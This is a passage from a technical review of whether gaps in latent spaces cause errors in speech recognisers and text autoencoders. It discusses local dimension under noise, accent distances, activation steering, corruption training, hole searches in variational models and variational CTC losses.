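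$$-\left( \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \log \frac{r_i}{r_k} \right)^{-1}.$$

Three neighbours at distances of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 give an estimate of 1.2. Neighbours at 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 12.8, because the count rises from zero to three over a small increase in radius.

They added babble, a second speaker or random noise to the 918 Librispeech clips. They also computed adversarial noise, which is designed to make the recogniser fail. One type of adversarial noise aimed directly at the transcript. The table shows some of the results for WavLM, with the increase in local dimension followed by the increase in word error rate in percentage points:

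| Speech level above the noise | Second speaker | Babble | Attack on the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 decibels | 4.63 / 100 | 3.50 / 72 | 10.51 / 84 |
| 10 decibels | 2.98 / 46 | 1.88 / 11 | 5.71 / 46 |
| 20 decibels | 1.49 / 10 | 0.92 / 1 | 3.42 / 20 |
| 40 decibels | 0.43 / 0 | 0.45 / 0 | 1.42 / 3 |

For each kind of noise, the local dimension and the error rate rose together as the noise got louder. The two were much less closely related across kinds of noise. At 10 decibels, the second speaker and the attack caused the same number of errors, but the attack raised the local dimension almost twice as much. At 0 decibels, the second speaker caused the most errors but raised the local dimension less than half as much as the attack. The second speaker could plausibly cause these errors without any gap in the latent space, because a second voice is ordinary speech and the recogniser may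 transcribe some of its words.

A high local dimension also does not mean that a frame is far from its neighbours. The estimate stays the same if all the distances in the formula become ten times as large, so a completely isolated frame can have a low value. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues took the neighbours from recordings with the same kind and level of noise and rescaled each set of vectors separately, so their estimates describe the shape of the noisy data, not its distance from the training frames.

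Some of the error rates may be misprints. The increases for ordinary noise are identical to two decimals for WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 at every level, which would be a remarkable coincidence for two different models. For wav2vec 2.0, each attack's success rates also fit the other attack's error rates much better than its own. At 20 decibels, for instance, the attack on the transcript reportedly added at least 20 points to the word error rate on 78% of clips, the threshold for success, yet the average increase was 5 points. The general trend with loudness probably still holds, but the figures are too unreliable to compare the two models.

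### Accents and the distance from native speakers

An accent, which changes the pronunciation of a whole recording, is one of the main examples of unfamiliar input. In *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tested two sizes of Whisper and two newer recognisers, Parakeet and Canary, on six collections of accented English. For each layer, they averaged the vectors of all native speakers' recordings and measured the cosine distance from this average to the vector of each non-native recording. They also scored each speaker's first language by how distantly it is related to English.

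In Whisper, recordings by speakers of more distant languages lay farther from the native centre. This correlation became clear in the early to middle layers and persisted in the later ones. Distance from the centre also correlated with word error rate, with the same pattern across layers. Cheng and colleagues plot these correlations but do not list the values.

Canary's vectors also lay farther from the native centre for more distant languages, but this distance was a weaker predictor of errors for Canary than for the other models. A recogniser can evidently represent accented speech separately from native speech and still transcribe it comparatively well.

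The relation between first language and errors also varied a lot. In separate regressions for each dataset and model, the language score explained between 1% and 56% of the variation in error measures between first languages. Errors increased with language distance in most datasets but decreased in Fair-Speech, a collection recorded in the United States, where the score explained 2% to 31% of the variation. Four listeners who tried to tell native from non-native speakers in that collection were right only 58.8% of the time, so many of the speakers may have had little foreign accent.

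A recording's distance from the centre of the native speakers' recordings is a poor substitute for its distance from the training data. Suppose a recogniser's training recordings form two groups, native speakers around 0 and Spanish speakers around 4. A new Spanish speaker at 4 is far from the native centre but close to many training recordings. Cheng and colleagues measured where accented recordings fall in the latent space and how often the recognisers get them wrong, but the correlation between the two does not show that one causes the other.

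### Moving the vectors on purpose

If the position of accented speech in the latent space causes errors, moving it towards native speech should reduce them. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* with Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio. They calculated the difference between the average vectors of standard English and of an accent, then added it to every time step in one encoder layer. The word error rate fell for all eight accents, including from 26.7% to 6.8% for Scottish speakers and from 14.3% to 10.2% for Hindi speakers.

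These are large effects, but the test makes them hard to interpret. For each accent, Sun and colleagues chose 100 clips on which the unmodified model had made errors and 100 on which it had made none. The starting error rate for Canadian speakers was 37.3%, so the rate on the clips with errors must have been around 75% if the clips were about equally long. A rate that high looks more like whole sentences going wrong than like an "s" turning into a "t". They also tried 32 layers and four strengths on the same clips, and report no error rates for a random shift of the same length. Some of the improvement could therefore come from disturbing a model that was stuck in a bad output, or from picking the best of many settings.

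Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, found much smaller effects with the same basic technique. In Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, they moved speakers from groups with more errors towards groups with fewer. After a broad search, they repeated 22 settings, and in nine of these the improvement was statistically distinguishable from zero. The largest reduction in word error rate was for Spanish speakers in HuBERT, from 11.96% to 11.27%, which closed about 8% of the gap to native English speakers. This result was based on only 36 clips.

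The vectors had often moved a long way. In one case, again in HuBERT, Bourrel and colleagues shifted the vectors for teenagers' speech towards those for speakers in their forties. A classifier trained to distinguish the two groups placed 18% of the teenagers' clips in the older group before the shift and 98% after it, and part of the effect lasted to the final layer. The error rate fell by 0.44 points, although the two groups' error rates differed by 9.9 points.

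In wav2vec 2.0, a similar shift from male to female speakers was almost complete in the next layer, but the error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. This failure to reduce errors is weak evidence about the effect of position, because the shift had nearly disappeared by the final layer and the vectors that reached the output head had hardly moved.

Neither experiment specifically moved frames into better-covered regions. Adding the same vector to every frame moves the centre of a group but leaves its scatter unchanged, and it may carry some frames away from the training data. A more direct test would move each frame towards training frames of the same phoneme.

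In *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR*, Gopal, Anshul and colleagues (2025) inserted a module between Whisper's frozen encoder and decoder that replaces each vector with the nearest of 1,024 learned points. Trained on pairs of clean and noisy recordings, the module learned to map noisy speech to the points for clean speech. On noisy recordings, the word error rate fell from 13.72% to 2.47%.

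Most of this improvement must have come from adapting to this particular dataset, although the explanation also predicts that errors will fall when the module moves stray vectors back to familiar places. Unmodified Whisper had an error rate of 12.79% on the clean versions of the same recordings, so noise accounted for less than one point of the original 13.72%. An ordinary trained adapter, which does not replace vectors with fixed points, reached 3.78%. A version with 512 fixed points reached 3.89% when trained only to transcribe, and 2.87% when also trained to compare noisy with clean speech and identify the noise.

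Gopal and colleagues also compared the vectors of clean and noisy versions moment by moment. The largest distances were mostly in the silences, which fits Kovalev and Manocha's finding that noise in pauses produced larger shifts.

### Adding training data around unseen speech

In *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection*, Rai, Kumar J and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to tell natural from synthetic speech in Indian languages, using averaged vectors from a frozen Whisper encoder. They varied the coverage of the training data, using up to four speech-generating systems, and tested the detector on two others. Because the encoder was frozen, the test clips kept the same vectors and only the detector's decision boundary could change.

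The detector recognised only 7.6% of the clips from the unseen systems as synthetic when it was trained on speech from one system, Indic F5, and 51.1% when it was trained on speech from all four training systems. The total amount of synthetic training speech stayed the same, so the gain came from variety. This is good evidence that the output for unfamiliar clips depends on which other regions the training data cover, as premise 4 implies.

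Rai and colleagues conclude that a training system helps most when it lies close to the unseen ones. They measured the distance between the average vectors of the systems, and the four detectors trained on a single system gave these results:

| Training system | Distance to unseen system XTTS | Distance to unseen system FreeVC | Unseen clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVoice | 1.27 | 1.92 | 28.6% |
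| Indic F5 | 2.15 | 2.33 | 7.6% |
| Indic VITS | 2.68 | 2.69 | 10.7% |
| Meta M4 | 2.97 | 3.41 | 8.9% |

OmniVoice is the closest and does best, but the second closest, Indic F5, does worst. The average vectors of both unseen systems are closer to Indic F5 than to natural speech, which is 2.51 from XTTS and 2.44 from FreeVC. A detector that chose the nearer average would label both systems as synthetic, but the trained detector classified more than nine in ten of their clips as natural.

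Distance does not predict the results of combining systems either. Adding Indic F5 to OmniVoice raised the share only from 28.6% to 30.4%. Adding Indic VITS, which is farther from both unseen systems, raised it to 49.1%, almost as high as with all four. Each additional system changes the boundary everywhere, so even one far from the unseen clips can move it in the right direction.

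## Evidence from models that encode and generate text

The idea of harmful gaps in a latent space appeared in text generation before speech recognition, partly because a text decoder can turn any point in the space into readable text. Most of the studies use autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a text into latent vectors and a decoder tries to reconstruct the text from them.

A model that encodes and generates text can fail in two ways. The decoder may write bad text from a vector that did not come from real text, such as a random point or the imperfect output of another network. The encoder may also map an unseen text to a vector that the decoder decodes incorrectly. A recogniser can have only the encoder problem, because all its latent vectors come from recordings, but most of the evidence from text is about the decoder problem.

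### Sentences decoded between two others

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2016), Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues encoded two sentences and decoded points along the straight line between the two latent vectors. With a deterministic autoencoder, the path from a sentence about buying groceries to one about horses passed through "horses are to buy any groceries". With a variational autoencoder, the intermediate sentences were mostly grammatical. Bowman and colleagues judged this by reading examples.

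Bahuleyan (2018), in *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models*, trained a deterministic model and a variational model on 78,000 short descriptions of everyday scenes. He decoded points in the latent space between "two boys are performing their fencing skills" and "a white man is eating alone inside a restaurant", and judged the results by reading them. One of the deterministic model's intermediate sentences was "a young man is eating air inside a theater". The variational model produced sensible sentences, such as "two men are playing video games", but it did not reproduce the two original sentences, changing the fencing skills to martial arts and the white man to a homeless man.

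He measured reconstruction with BLEU-4, which counts how many four-word sequences the output shares with the original. The scores depended on the weight of the KL term, the penalty that pulls each input's distribution towards the prior:

| Weight of the KL term | BLEU-4 | Sentences decoded from random points |
|---|---|---|
| None (deterministic) | 73.7 | mostly ungrammatical |
| 0.001 | 72.1 | mostly ungrammatical |
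| Raised gradually to 0.047 | 36.5 | mostly correct and varied |
| 1 | 2.1 | always "a man is sitting on a bench" |

The model that generated the best random sentences was therefore much worse than the deterministic one at reproducing its input. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for a generator, but a recogniser that wrote "martial arts" for "fencing skills" would be useless. The KL term may also not be the only reason the sentences were better. Bahuleyan trained that model with word dropout, which hides some of the previous words from the decoder so that it has to rely on the latent vector, but he didn't use word dropout for the models with a constant KL weight.

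In another test, Bahuleyan moved the latent vector of a sentence up to about three standard deviations in random directions and decoded the result. The variational model produced a different sentence each time, such as "a guy and the dogs are holding hands" for "a dog with its mouth open is running". The deterministic model always produced the same sentence as it did from the unshifted vector. Bahuleyan attributes this to empty regions of the latent space that contain no useful encodings. But if the shifted vectors did land in empty regions, the decoder's output stayed the same there, which is the stability a recogniser needs. A deterministic encoder also has no standard deviation, and Bahuleyan does not explain what he used instead, so the steps may have differed in size between the two models.

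Newer autoencoders produce readable text from latent points between two inputs, even with a deterministic encoder. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) convert a small language model into an autoencoder called LLMAE. Its early layers compress a document of up to 1,024 tokens into 256 latent vectors, and its later layers write the document from them. Decoding the midpoint between two documents usually produced recognisable, locally coherent text. This text was rarely a sensible average of the two meanings, and more often kept the sentence structure of one or both documents while swapping names, actions or descriptions.

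In *CRoCoDiL*, Uziel, Belhasin and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on 1,000 random pairs of Python programs and scored the results automatically. Their decoder starts from a fully masked text and fills it in, guided by the latent vectors. Even halfway between two unrelated programs, the output stayed fluent and varied, with only a moderate increase in perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts a text, so lower values mean more natural text.

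These decoders were trained on far more text than the models of 2016 and 2018, and a decoder that writes well tends to produce fluent text from almost any vector. Fluent text decoded from points between two inputs is therefore weak evidence that a latent space has no gaps, and clumsy text may be due to a weak decoder rather than a gap.

### Similar sequences can end up far apart

Premise 3 says that the encoder can place a near-duplicate in an uncovered region. The closest test of this in the text literature uses artificial data. In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020) drew five random sequences of 50 zeros and ones, then made a group of 100 variants from each by flipping each digit with a probability of 0.2. On average, two variants from the same group differ in 16 places and two from different groups in about 25.

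They trained an adversarial autoencoder with a deterministic encoder on these sequences, using only two latent dimensions so that they could plot the latent space. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the encoder's latent vectors from random draws from a prior, and trained the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. The trained model reconstructed all 500 sequences perfectly, but the five groups were mixed together in the latent space. More latent dimensions gave similar results.

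Shen and colleagues then flipped each digit of a sequence with a probability of 0.2 before encoding it, and trained the same model to reconstruct the original. The groups now formed clear clusters, and the model still reconstructed uncorrupted sequences perfectly.

The first model's discriminator did no better than chance at telling encoded points from draws from the prior, so the 500 points were spread over the plane much like random draws. Gaps between clusters therefore can't explain why the model separated similar sequences. An encoder can scatter similar inputs even when the points fill the space well.

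The scattering costs nothing because an autoencoder only has to tell its training sequences apart. If two sequences swap places in the latent space, the decoder can swap its outputs too, and every reconstruction is as good as before. Shen and colleagues prove this for a fixed set of $n$ latent points and a decoder $G$ whose log-probabilities have a limited stretch factor. For every one-to-one assignment $E$ of training sequences to those points, the best achievable value of

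$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_G(x_i \mid E(x_i))$$

is the same.

To see how corruption changes this, take the sequences 0000, 0001, 1110 and 1111 and the latent values 0, 1, 10 and 11. Suppose that moving by 1 in the latent space can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. One arrangement keeps similar sequences together, with 0000 and 0001 at 0 and 1. Another separates them, with 0000 and 1110 at 0 and 1, and 0001 and 1111 at 10 and 11. Corruption replaces the input with its similar partner half the time. The table gives the highest probability that the decoder can assign to the original sequence:

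| Arrangement | Without corruption | With corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sequences together | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Similar sequences apart | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Without corruption, the decoder has to give different outputs at 0 and 1 in either arrangement, and the limit on its steepness keeps it from being certain. With corruption, the vector for 0001 could have come from 0000, so the decoder should give each sequence a probability of one half. If the two sequences are neighbours, the decoder can give the same output at both points. If 0000 and 1110 are neighbours instead, it needs different outputs at points only 1 apart, and loses accuracy. Training on corrupted input therefore favours keeping similar sequences together.

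The experiment tests premise 3 imperfectly because sequences that differ in 16 of 50 places are similar but hardly near-duplicates, and because all 500 sequences were training examples. The proof also assumes an encoder that can produce any arrangement, and it leaves out the training process, which may favour some arrangements even when the loss does not.

Results on Yelp reviews suggest that training with randomly deleted words brings similar sentences closer together in the latent space. For each unseen test sentence, Shen and colleagues found the ten most similar sentences by edit distance and counted how many were also among its nearest neighbours in the latent space. Training with deleted words raised this share by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, above that of every other model they tried, including a variational one. The model trained without corruption still placed some related sentences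 near each other. Its nearest neighbours for "i have been known to eat two meals a day here" included a sentence about having eaten somewhere for years, but also "i love this arena".

That model's decoder also reconstructed the Yelp sentences almost perfectly, even though its encoder often placed similar sentences far apart. A large move in the latent space was not enough to cause an error, much as Kovalev and Manocha found when they added quiet noise to speech.

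Training pushes a speech recogniser more strongly than an autoencoder to keep similar inputs together. An autoencoder must produce a different output for every training sequence, whereas a recogniser must give thousands of recordings of "s" the same label. Shared labels have a similar effect to the corruption in the four-sequence example, because a decoder of limited steepness does better when inputs with the same output are neighbours. wav2vec 2.0 is also trained on corrupted input, with random stretches of each recording blanked out. Shen and colleagues' finding that nothing forces a deterministic encoder to keep similar inputs together is about encoders trained to reproduce their inputs rather than transcribe them.

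### A search for holes in variational models

Bahuleyan writes that the latent space of a variational autoencoder has no empty regions. Li and colleagues defined a hole differently, as a place where a small step changes the decoded text abnormally, and tested five variational text models for such holes. They trained each model on four datasets: Yelp reviews, Yahoo questions and answers, scene descriptions, and Wikipedia. All the models had 32 latent dimensions.

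Checking the whole space is impossible. A grid with 50 points per dimension would have $50^{32}$, or about $10^{54}$, points. Li and colleagues therefore used a tree search:

1. They reduce the 32 dimensions to the eight directions in which the training vectors vary most.
2. They draw a box around eight encoded training sentences and pick a random starting point inside it.
3. From there they move along each of the eight directions in tiny steps, convert every point back to 32 dimensions and decode it.
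4. They compare the change in the output with the length of the step. If the ratio is unusually large, they record a hole and start new paths from it.

A run ends after 200 holes. With 50 runs for each combination of model and dataset, they collected 10,000 holes per combination.

They decoded a sentence from each hole and another from a normal point right next to it, and measured the perplexity of both. They also decoded vectors with the same coordinates using an untrained model. The average perplexities for the simplest of the five models were:

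| Dataset | In a hole | Next to a hole | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 428 | 386 | 18,241 |
| Yahoo | 872 | 831 | 18,736 |
| Scene descriptions | 1,569 | 1,529 | 41,247 |
| Wikipedia | 2,443 | 2,357 | 5,377 |

Text from the holes was less natural than text from the points beside them in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The difference ranged from 1% to 15% and was statistically significant in all but two combinations, both on Yelp. In one example, a hole produced "the bridge was an old gentleman", while the point next to it produced "a married couple is resting". Variational training therefore leaves places where the decoder's output changes abruptly and is somewhat less natural.

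Li and colleagues also conclude that the holes are not empty of information, as Xu and colleagues had proposed, because text from the holes mostly follows basic grammar, whereas an untrained model strings random words together. The conclusion is reasonable, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because a trained decoder has learned English grammar and can use it whatever vector it receives. To show that a hole contains information about particular sentences, Li and colleagues would have to compare its output with that of a meaningless vector in the same trained decoder.

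Xu and colleagues also meant a different kind of hole, one with low density. The search box surrounds real training sentences, but only in eight dimensions. When the method converts a point back to 32 dimensions, it sets the other 24 directions to their averages, so the point may be far from those sentences in the full space. It remains an open question whether the holes found this way have low density.

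The number of holes is weaker evidence than their effect on the text. In a run on Wikipedia, the search found more than 200 holes on only 85 paths, and Li and colleagues conclude that holes are everywhere. But they define a hole relative to the other ratios, as a value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If the ratios followed a normal distribution, about one point in 290 would exceed that threshold even in a very smooth space, and each path has many points because the steps are tiny.

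They also report that models with more densely packed holes wrote less natural text. In each dataset, the rank correlation between perplexity and the number of paths needed to find 200 holes was −0.70 or stronger. Each correlation comes from only five models, none with a deterministic encoder. The study is good evidence that variational models have holes, but it can't show whether they have fewer than deterministic models.

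### Noise added to text vectors

Several recent systems write text by generating a latent vector and then decoding it. The generated vector is never exactly right, so their developers test how much error the decoder tolerates.

Meta's report *Large Concept Models* (December 2024) tests how well SONAR, an encoder and decoder for whole sentences, tolerates noise. It calls a sentence's vector fragile if a small change to the vector destroys much of the sentence's meaning. The researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the vectors, decoded them and compared the results with the original sentences. Long sentences were more fragile than short ones. A fine-tuned version of the decoder lost quality more slowly as the noise increased. Fragility therefore depends partly on the decoder, and developers can reduce it without changing where the encoder places the training sentences.

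Pathak and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every number in LLMAE's latent vectors. For the version based on Google's Gemma model, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

| Standard deviation of the noise | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 24.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 24.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.991 | 24.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.927 | 31.2 |

The latent values in this version had a standard deviation of about 5, so even the strongest noise was only a tenth as large, although a few extreme values inflate the standard deviation.

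The scale matters even more in a comparison of two versions based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In one of them, an extra penalty pushed the latent vectors of each training batch towards a standard normal distribution, and a small additional layer refined them. The encoder remained deterministic. The table gives the similarity between the text decoded with noise and the text decoded without it:

| Version | Standard deviation of the latent numbers | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 | Noise 2.0 |
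|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 2.21 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| With the penalty and extra layer | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.853 | 0.263 |

The version with the penalty is the more robust of the two when noise is measured relative to the spread of the latent numbers. By that measure, noise of 1.0 in the version with the penalty is slightly stronger than noise of 2.0 in the other, yet the similarity is 0.999 with the penalty and 0.973 without it. The version with the penalty looks far more fragile when both receive noise of 2.0, but Pathak and colleagues warn against comparing them directly because the penalty also shrank its vectors.

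Random noise is also a mild test. Each document has 256 × 896 = 229,376 latent numbers, so random noise hardly moves the latent vectors towards any particular decision boundary. Changing a word in the input shifts the vectors in a direction that the encoder has learned to use, so a decoder could tolerate a lot of noise and still react strongly to one changed word.

Uziel and colleagues tested whether training with noise makes a decoder more tolerant of noise. They trained one version of CRoCoDiL with Gaussian noise on the latent vectors and another without it. The noise reduced the average cosine similarity between the clean and noisy vectors to about 0.8, which in a space with many dimensions means that the noise was about three quarters as long as the vector itself. They then hid 90% of the tokens in Python programs of 1,024 tokens and had each version fill them in from increasingly noisy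 vectors. Accuracy fell gradually for the version trained with noise, but much earlier and more steeply for the other. They plot the accuracies without listing them.

This is good evidence that training with noise remedies the decoder problem, because the two versions differed only in the noise. The noise made the decoder reliable over a larger area around each training vector. But Uziel and colleagues applied it after encoding, so the test did not involve unseen or altered programs.

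More noise does not always improve the whole system. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*, describe a ByteDance model that generates latent vectors and decodes them with a variational autoencoder. They varied the ratio of signal to noise in the latent vectors during training and measured average accuracy on three language tasks. Three fixed ratios, from most to least noise, scored 18.8%, 21.8% and 20.6%. A learned ratio ended up with much less noise than any of the fixed ones and scored 22.1%. These scores depend on the generator as well as the decoder, so they do not measure how much noise the decoder tolerates.

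Guo and colleagues also explain why some errors that matter in recognition are acceptable in generation. A generated vector only has to fall in a region that decodes to acceptable text. In one of their examples, the original story says that a character stood "at" the bow of a ship, and the model generated "on" instead. That change is acceptable in a story, though it would be an error in a transcript.

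### Unseen text in a nearly empty space

Pathak and colleagues' tests of LLMAE on documents outside its training data also provide evidence about the encoder problem. The best version reproduced 97.4% of 500 unseen news texts word for word, although it was trained on only 1.4 million texts, a tiny number for a latent space of 229,376 dimensions. It should have reconstructed few of the unseen texts if such texts were usually encoded into uncovered regions and failed there.

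They also varied the number of latent vectors per document. Each added vector makes the space larger and the training data sparser. The table shows the share of documents reproduced exactly and, for Gemma, the average word edit distance. This distance is the number of word edits needed to correct the output, divided by the document's length. These versions had neither the penalty nor the extra layer.

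| Latent vectors | Qwen, exact | Gemma, exact | Gemma, word edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0% | 8.4% | 163% |
| 128 | 34.4% | 1.8% | 434% |
| 256 | 92.8% | 53.6% | 1.8% |
| 512 | 98.6% | 54.6% | 7.9% |
| 1,024 | 98.6% | 70.0% | 84.5% |

With Qwen, a larger and emptier latent space never made the results worse. This agrees with the image experiments by Rubenstein and colleagues, in which extra latent dimensions improved the reconstruction of unseen photographs. Gemma, by contrast, reproduced more documents exactly with 1,024 vectors than with 256, but made severe errors in the others. Gaps in the latent space may explain these errors, but so may difficulties in training, since Gemma's results also depended heavily on the order of the training texts.

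Another test set contained less familiar texts, which GPT-4o had written in styles ranging from literary to professional in response to images. The best Qwen version reproduced 82.4% of them exactly, compared with 97.4% of the news texts. The errors were small, with an average word edit distance of 0.10%. The gap explanation would predict this lower rate of exact reproduction, but unusual words or formatting could also cause it. To separate these causes, researchers could change single words in training documents and check whether errors become more common as the latent vectors move farther from the originals.

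## Whether mapping inputs to distributions removes the problem

A variational encoder draws a different latent vector for the same frame on every training pass, so the output head is trained on an area around each training example instead of a single point. According to premise 5, this would prevent the errors that gaps cause. It can work only if those areas stay wide throughout training, but the losses that Nan and colleagues derive allow them to shrink to single points.

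### The lower bound

In a variational recogniser, the probability of a transcript $y$ is an average over all the latent sequences $Z$ that the recording $X$ could produce:

$$p(y \mid X) = \int p(y \mid X, Z)\, p(Z \mid X)\, dZ.$$

Here $p(Z \mid X)$ is the prior. The integral is intractable, so Nan and colleagues introduce an encoder distribution $q(Z \mid X)$ and maximise a quantity that never exceeds $\log p(y \mid X)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the integral into an average over draws from $q$:

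$$\log p(y \mid X) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[ \frac{p(y \mid X, Z)\, p(Z \mid X)}{q(Z \mid X)} \right].$$

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. This gives the variational lower bound:

$$\log p(y \mid X) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y \mid X, Z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z \mid X)\,\|\,p(Z \mid X)\big).$$

The first term is high if the draws lead to the correct transcript. The KL term is zero if the encoder's distribution equals the prior, and positive otherwise.

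Suppose the latent variable has two possible values, and both $q$ and the prior give each a probability of 0.5. The correct transcript has a probability of 0.9 under one value and 0.1 under the other. Its true log-probability is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, but the bound is the average of $\log 0.9$ and $\log 0.1$, which is −1.20. Training on the bound therefore penalizes a single bad latent value more heavily than training on the true log-probability would. This helps robustness because the output head has to do well on nearly all the draws.

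### Two losses for CTC

Nan and colleagues derive one loss on the assumption that the latent vectors of different frames are independent given the recording. The KL term then splits into a sum over frames. The average over draws has no closed formula, so they estimate it from a single random $Z$ per recording and apply the ordinary CTC calculation to that. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \log \sum_{A \in F^{-1}(y)} \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid X, Z) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid X)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid X)\big).$$

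Nan and colleagues print this without the logarithm, although the lower bound requires it. As printed, their version would barely train a model, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1, so no improvement in the transcript could offset a KL total above 1 for the whole recording. With the logarithm, raising a transcript's probability from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-10}$ increases the log-probability by about 23.

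Nan and colleagues also give the KL term for Gaussians. Suppose that in one latent dimension the encoder's Gaussian has centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$, and the prior has centre $m$ and width $w$. That dimension then contributes

$$\log \frac{w}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - m)^2}{2w^2} - \frac{1}{2},$$

and the KL term for a frame is the total over all its dimensions.

Neighbouring frames usually contain similar sounds, so the other loss drops the independence assumption. It treats the latent vectors as a Markov chain, in which the prior for each frame depends on the latent vector of the frame before:

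$$\mathcal{L}_m = \log \sum_{A \in F^{-1}(y)} \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid X, Z) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{q(z_{t-1} \mid X)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid X)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, X)\big)\Big].$$

If the prior is centred on the previous latent value with a fixed width of 1, moving the encoder's centre from 0 to 4 in one frame adds 8 to the KL total, while moving it in four steps of 1 adds only 2. Such a prior makes the latent vectors change gradually over time within a recording, but it does not bring two similar recordings closer together, which premise 5 requires. Neither loss contains a term that compares one recording with another.

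### How a distribution shrinks back to a point

Nan and colleagues write that the prior can be either defined in advance or learned by a neural network. The difference is crucial. The table shows the KL cost of one latent number whose centre is 0, first for a fixed prior with centre 0 and width 1, then for a learned prior that copies the encoder:

| Width of the encoder's distribution | Fixed prior | Prior that copies the encoder |
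|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.11 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6.41 | 0 |

With a fixed prior, the penalty for narrowing the encoder's distribution grows without limit as its width approaches zero. A prior computed from the same recording can match the encoder's distribution at every width, so narrowing the distribution adds no penalty.

The objective then reduces to the average of $\log p(y \mid X, Z)$ over the draws. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the encoder maximises the objective by always producing the $Z$ with the highest value. Training can therefore turn the variational recogniser back into a deterministic one. The Markov version has the same weakness, because its prior is also conditioned on $X$ and need not depend on the previous latent vector. So the derivation by Nan and colleagues does not show that the latent space will be continuous and compact,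 as they predict.

A learned prior is safer if all recordings have to share it. Suppose the encoder uses the same width $\sigma$ everywhere, and its centres have a standard deviation of $s$ across the training data. The best shared Gaussian prior then leaves an average cost per dimension of

$$\frac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This value is 2.3 if the centres are spread ten times as widely as the noise, and 4.6 if a hundred times as widely. Shrinking all the vectors and the noise together does not change it, so a shared prior controls the size of the noise relative to the spacing of the data, and coverage depends on that ratio.

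Even with a fixed prior, a small weight on the KL term can leave almost no noise. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, explain why, using autoencoders for images. They approximate the decoder $D$ by a straight line around the centre $\mu$. The expected squared error for an image $x$ is then about

$$\|x - D(\mu)\|^2 + \sigma^2\, T(\mu),$$

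where $T(\mu)$ measures how strongly the decoder's output reacts to small changes in the latent vector. The second part always favours a smaller $\sigma$. The approximation leaves out a term of the same order, which vanishes only if the reconstruction is already accurate. With the decoder $D(z) = z^2$, a centre of 0 and a target of 1, a little noise actually lowers the expected error. For an accurate decoder, however, the conclusion holds.

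Adding a KL term with weight $\beta$ and a standard normal prior, the best variance is $\beta / (\beta + 2T)$. With $T = 1$, the width is 0.58 for $\beta = 1$ but only 0.022 for $\beta = 0.001$. Li, Zhou and colleagues measured the same tendency. In the table, PSNR measures reconstruction quality (higher is better), and a lower FID again means better generated images:

| Training | Latent variance | PSNR | FID |
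|---|---|---|---|
| KL weight 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 27.12 | 23.12 |
| KL weight 0.01 | 0.00001 | 26.71 | 22.87 |
| KL weight 1 | 0.07 | 25.45 | 23.18 |
| KL weight 8 | 0.94 | 22.29 | 27.54 |
| Direct reward for variance | 0.06 | 26.31 | 18.90 |

They note that image generators commonly use a KL weight of about 0.000001. An encoder trained with this weight is called variational, but its distributions are so narrow that using the centre instead of a random draw makes almost no difference.

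The last row comes from their own remedy, which replaces the KL term with a penalty of $\lambda/\sigma^2$ (plus a tiny constant in the denominator for stability). It produced about the same variance as a KL weight of 1 but much better generated images, so the average amount of noise does not determine how useful the noise is. The penalty leads to a width of about $(\lambda / T)^{1/4}$, which protects reconstruction quality because it is smallest where the decoder is most sensitive. In a recogniser, though, the penalty would add the least noise near the decision boundaries, where a near-duplicate is most at risk of error.

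A simpler way to keep the noise is to fix the width of each distribution and let the encoder output only the centre. This prevents the distributions from shrinking to points. Li, Zhou and colleagues mention models with a fixed width, but object that one width cannot suit all regions of the latent space.

### What noise can repair

If the noise survives training, its effect on the output head follows from a second-order expansion. Let $\ell(z)$ be the loss at latent vector $z$, and let $\epsilon$ be standard normal noise. For a small width $\sigma$,

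$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mu + \sigma \epsilon)\big] \approx \ell(\mu) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_{d} \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial z_d^2}(\mu).$$

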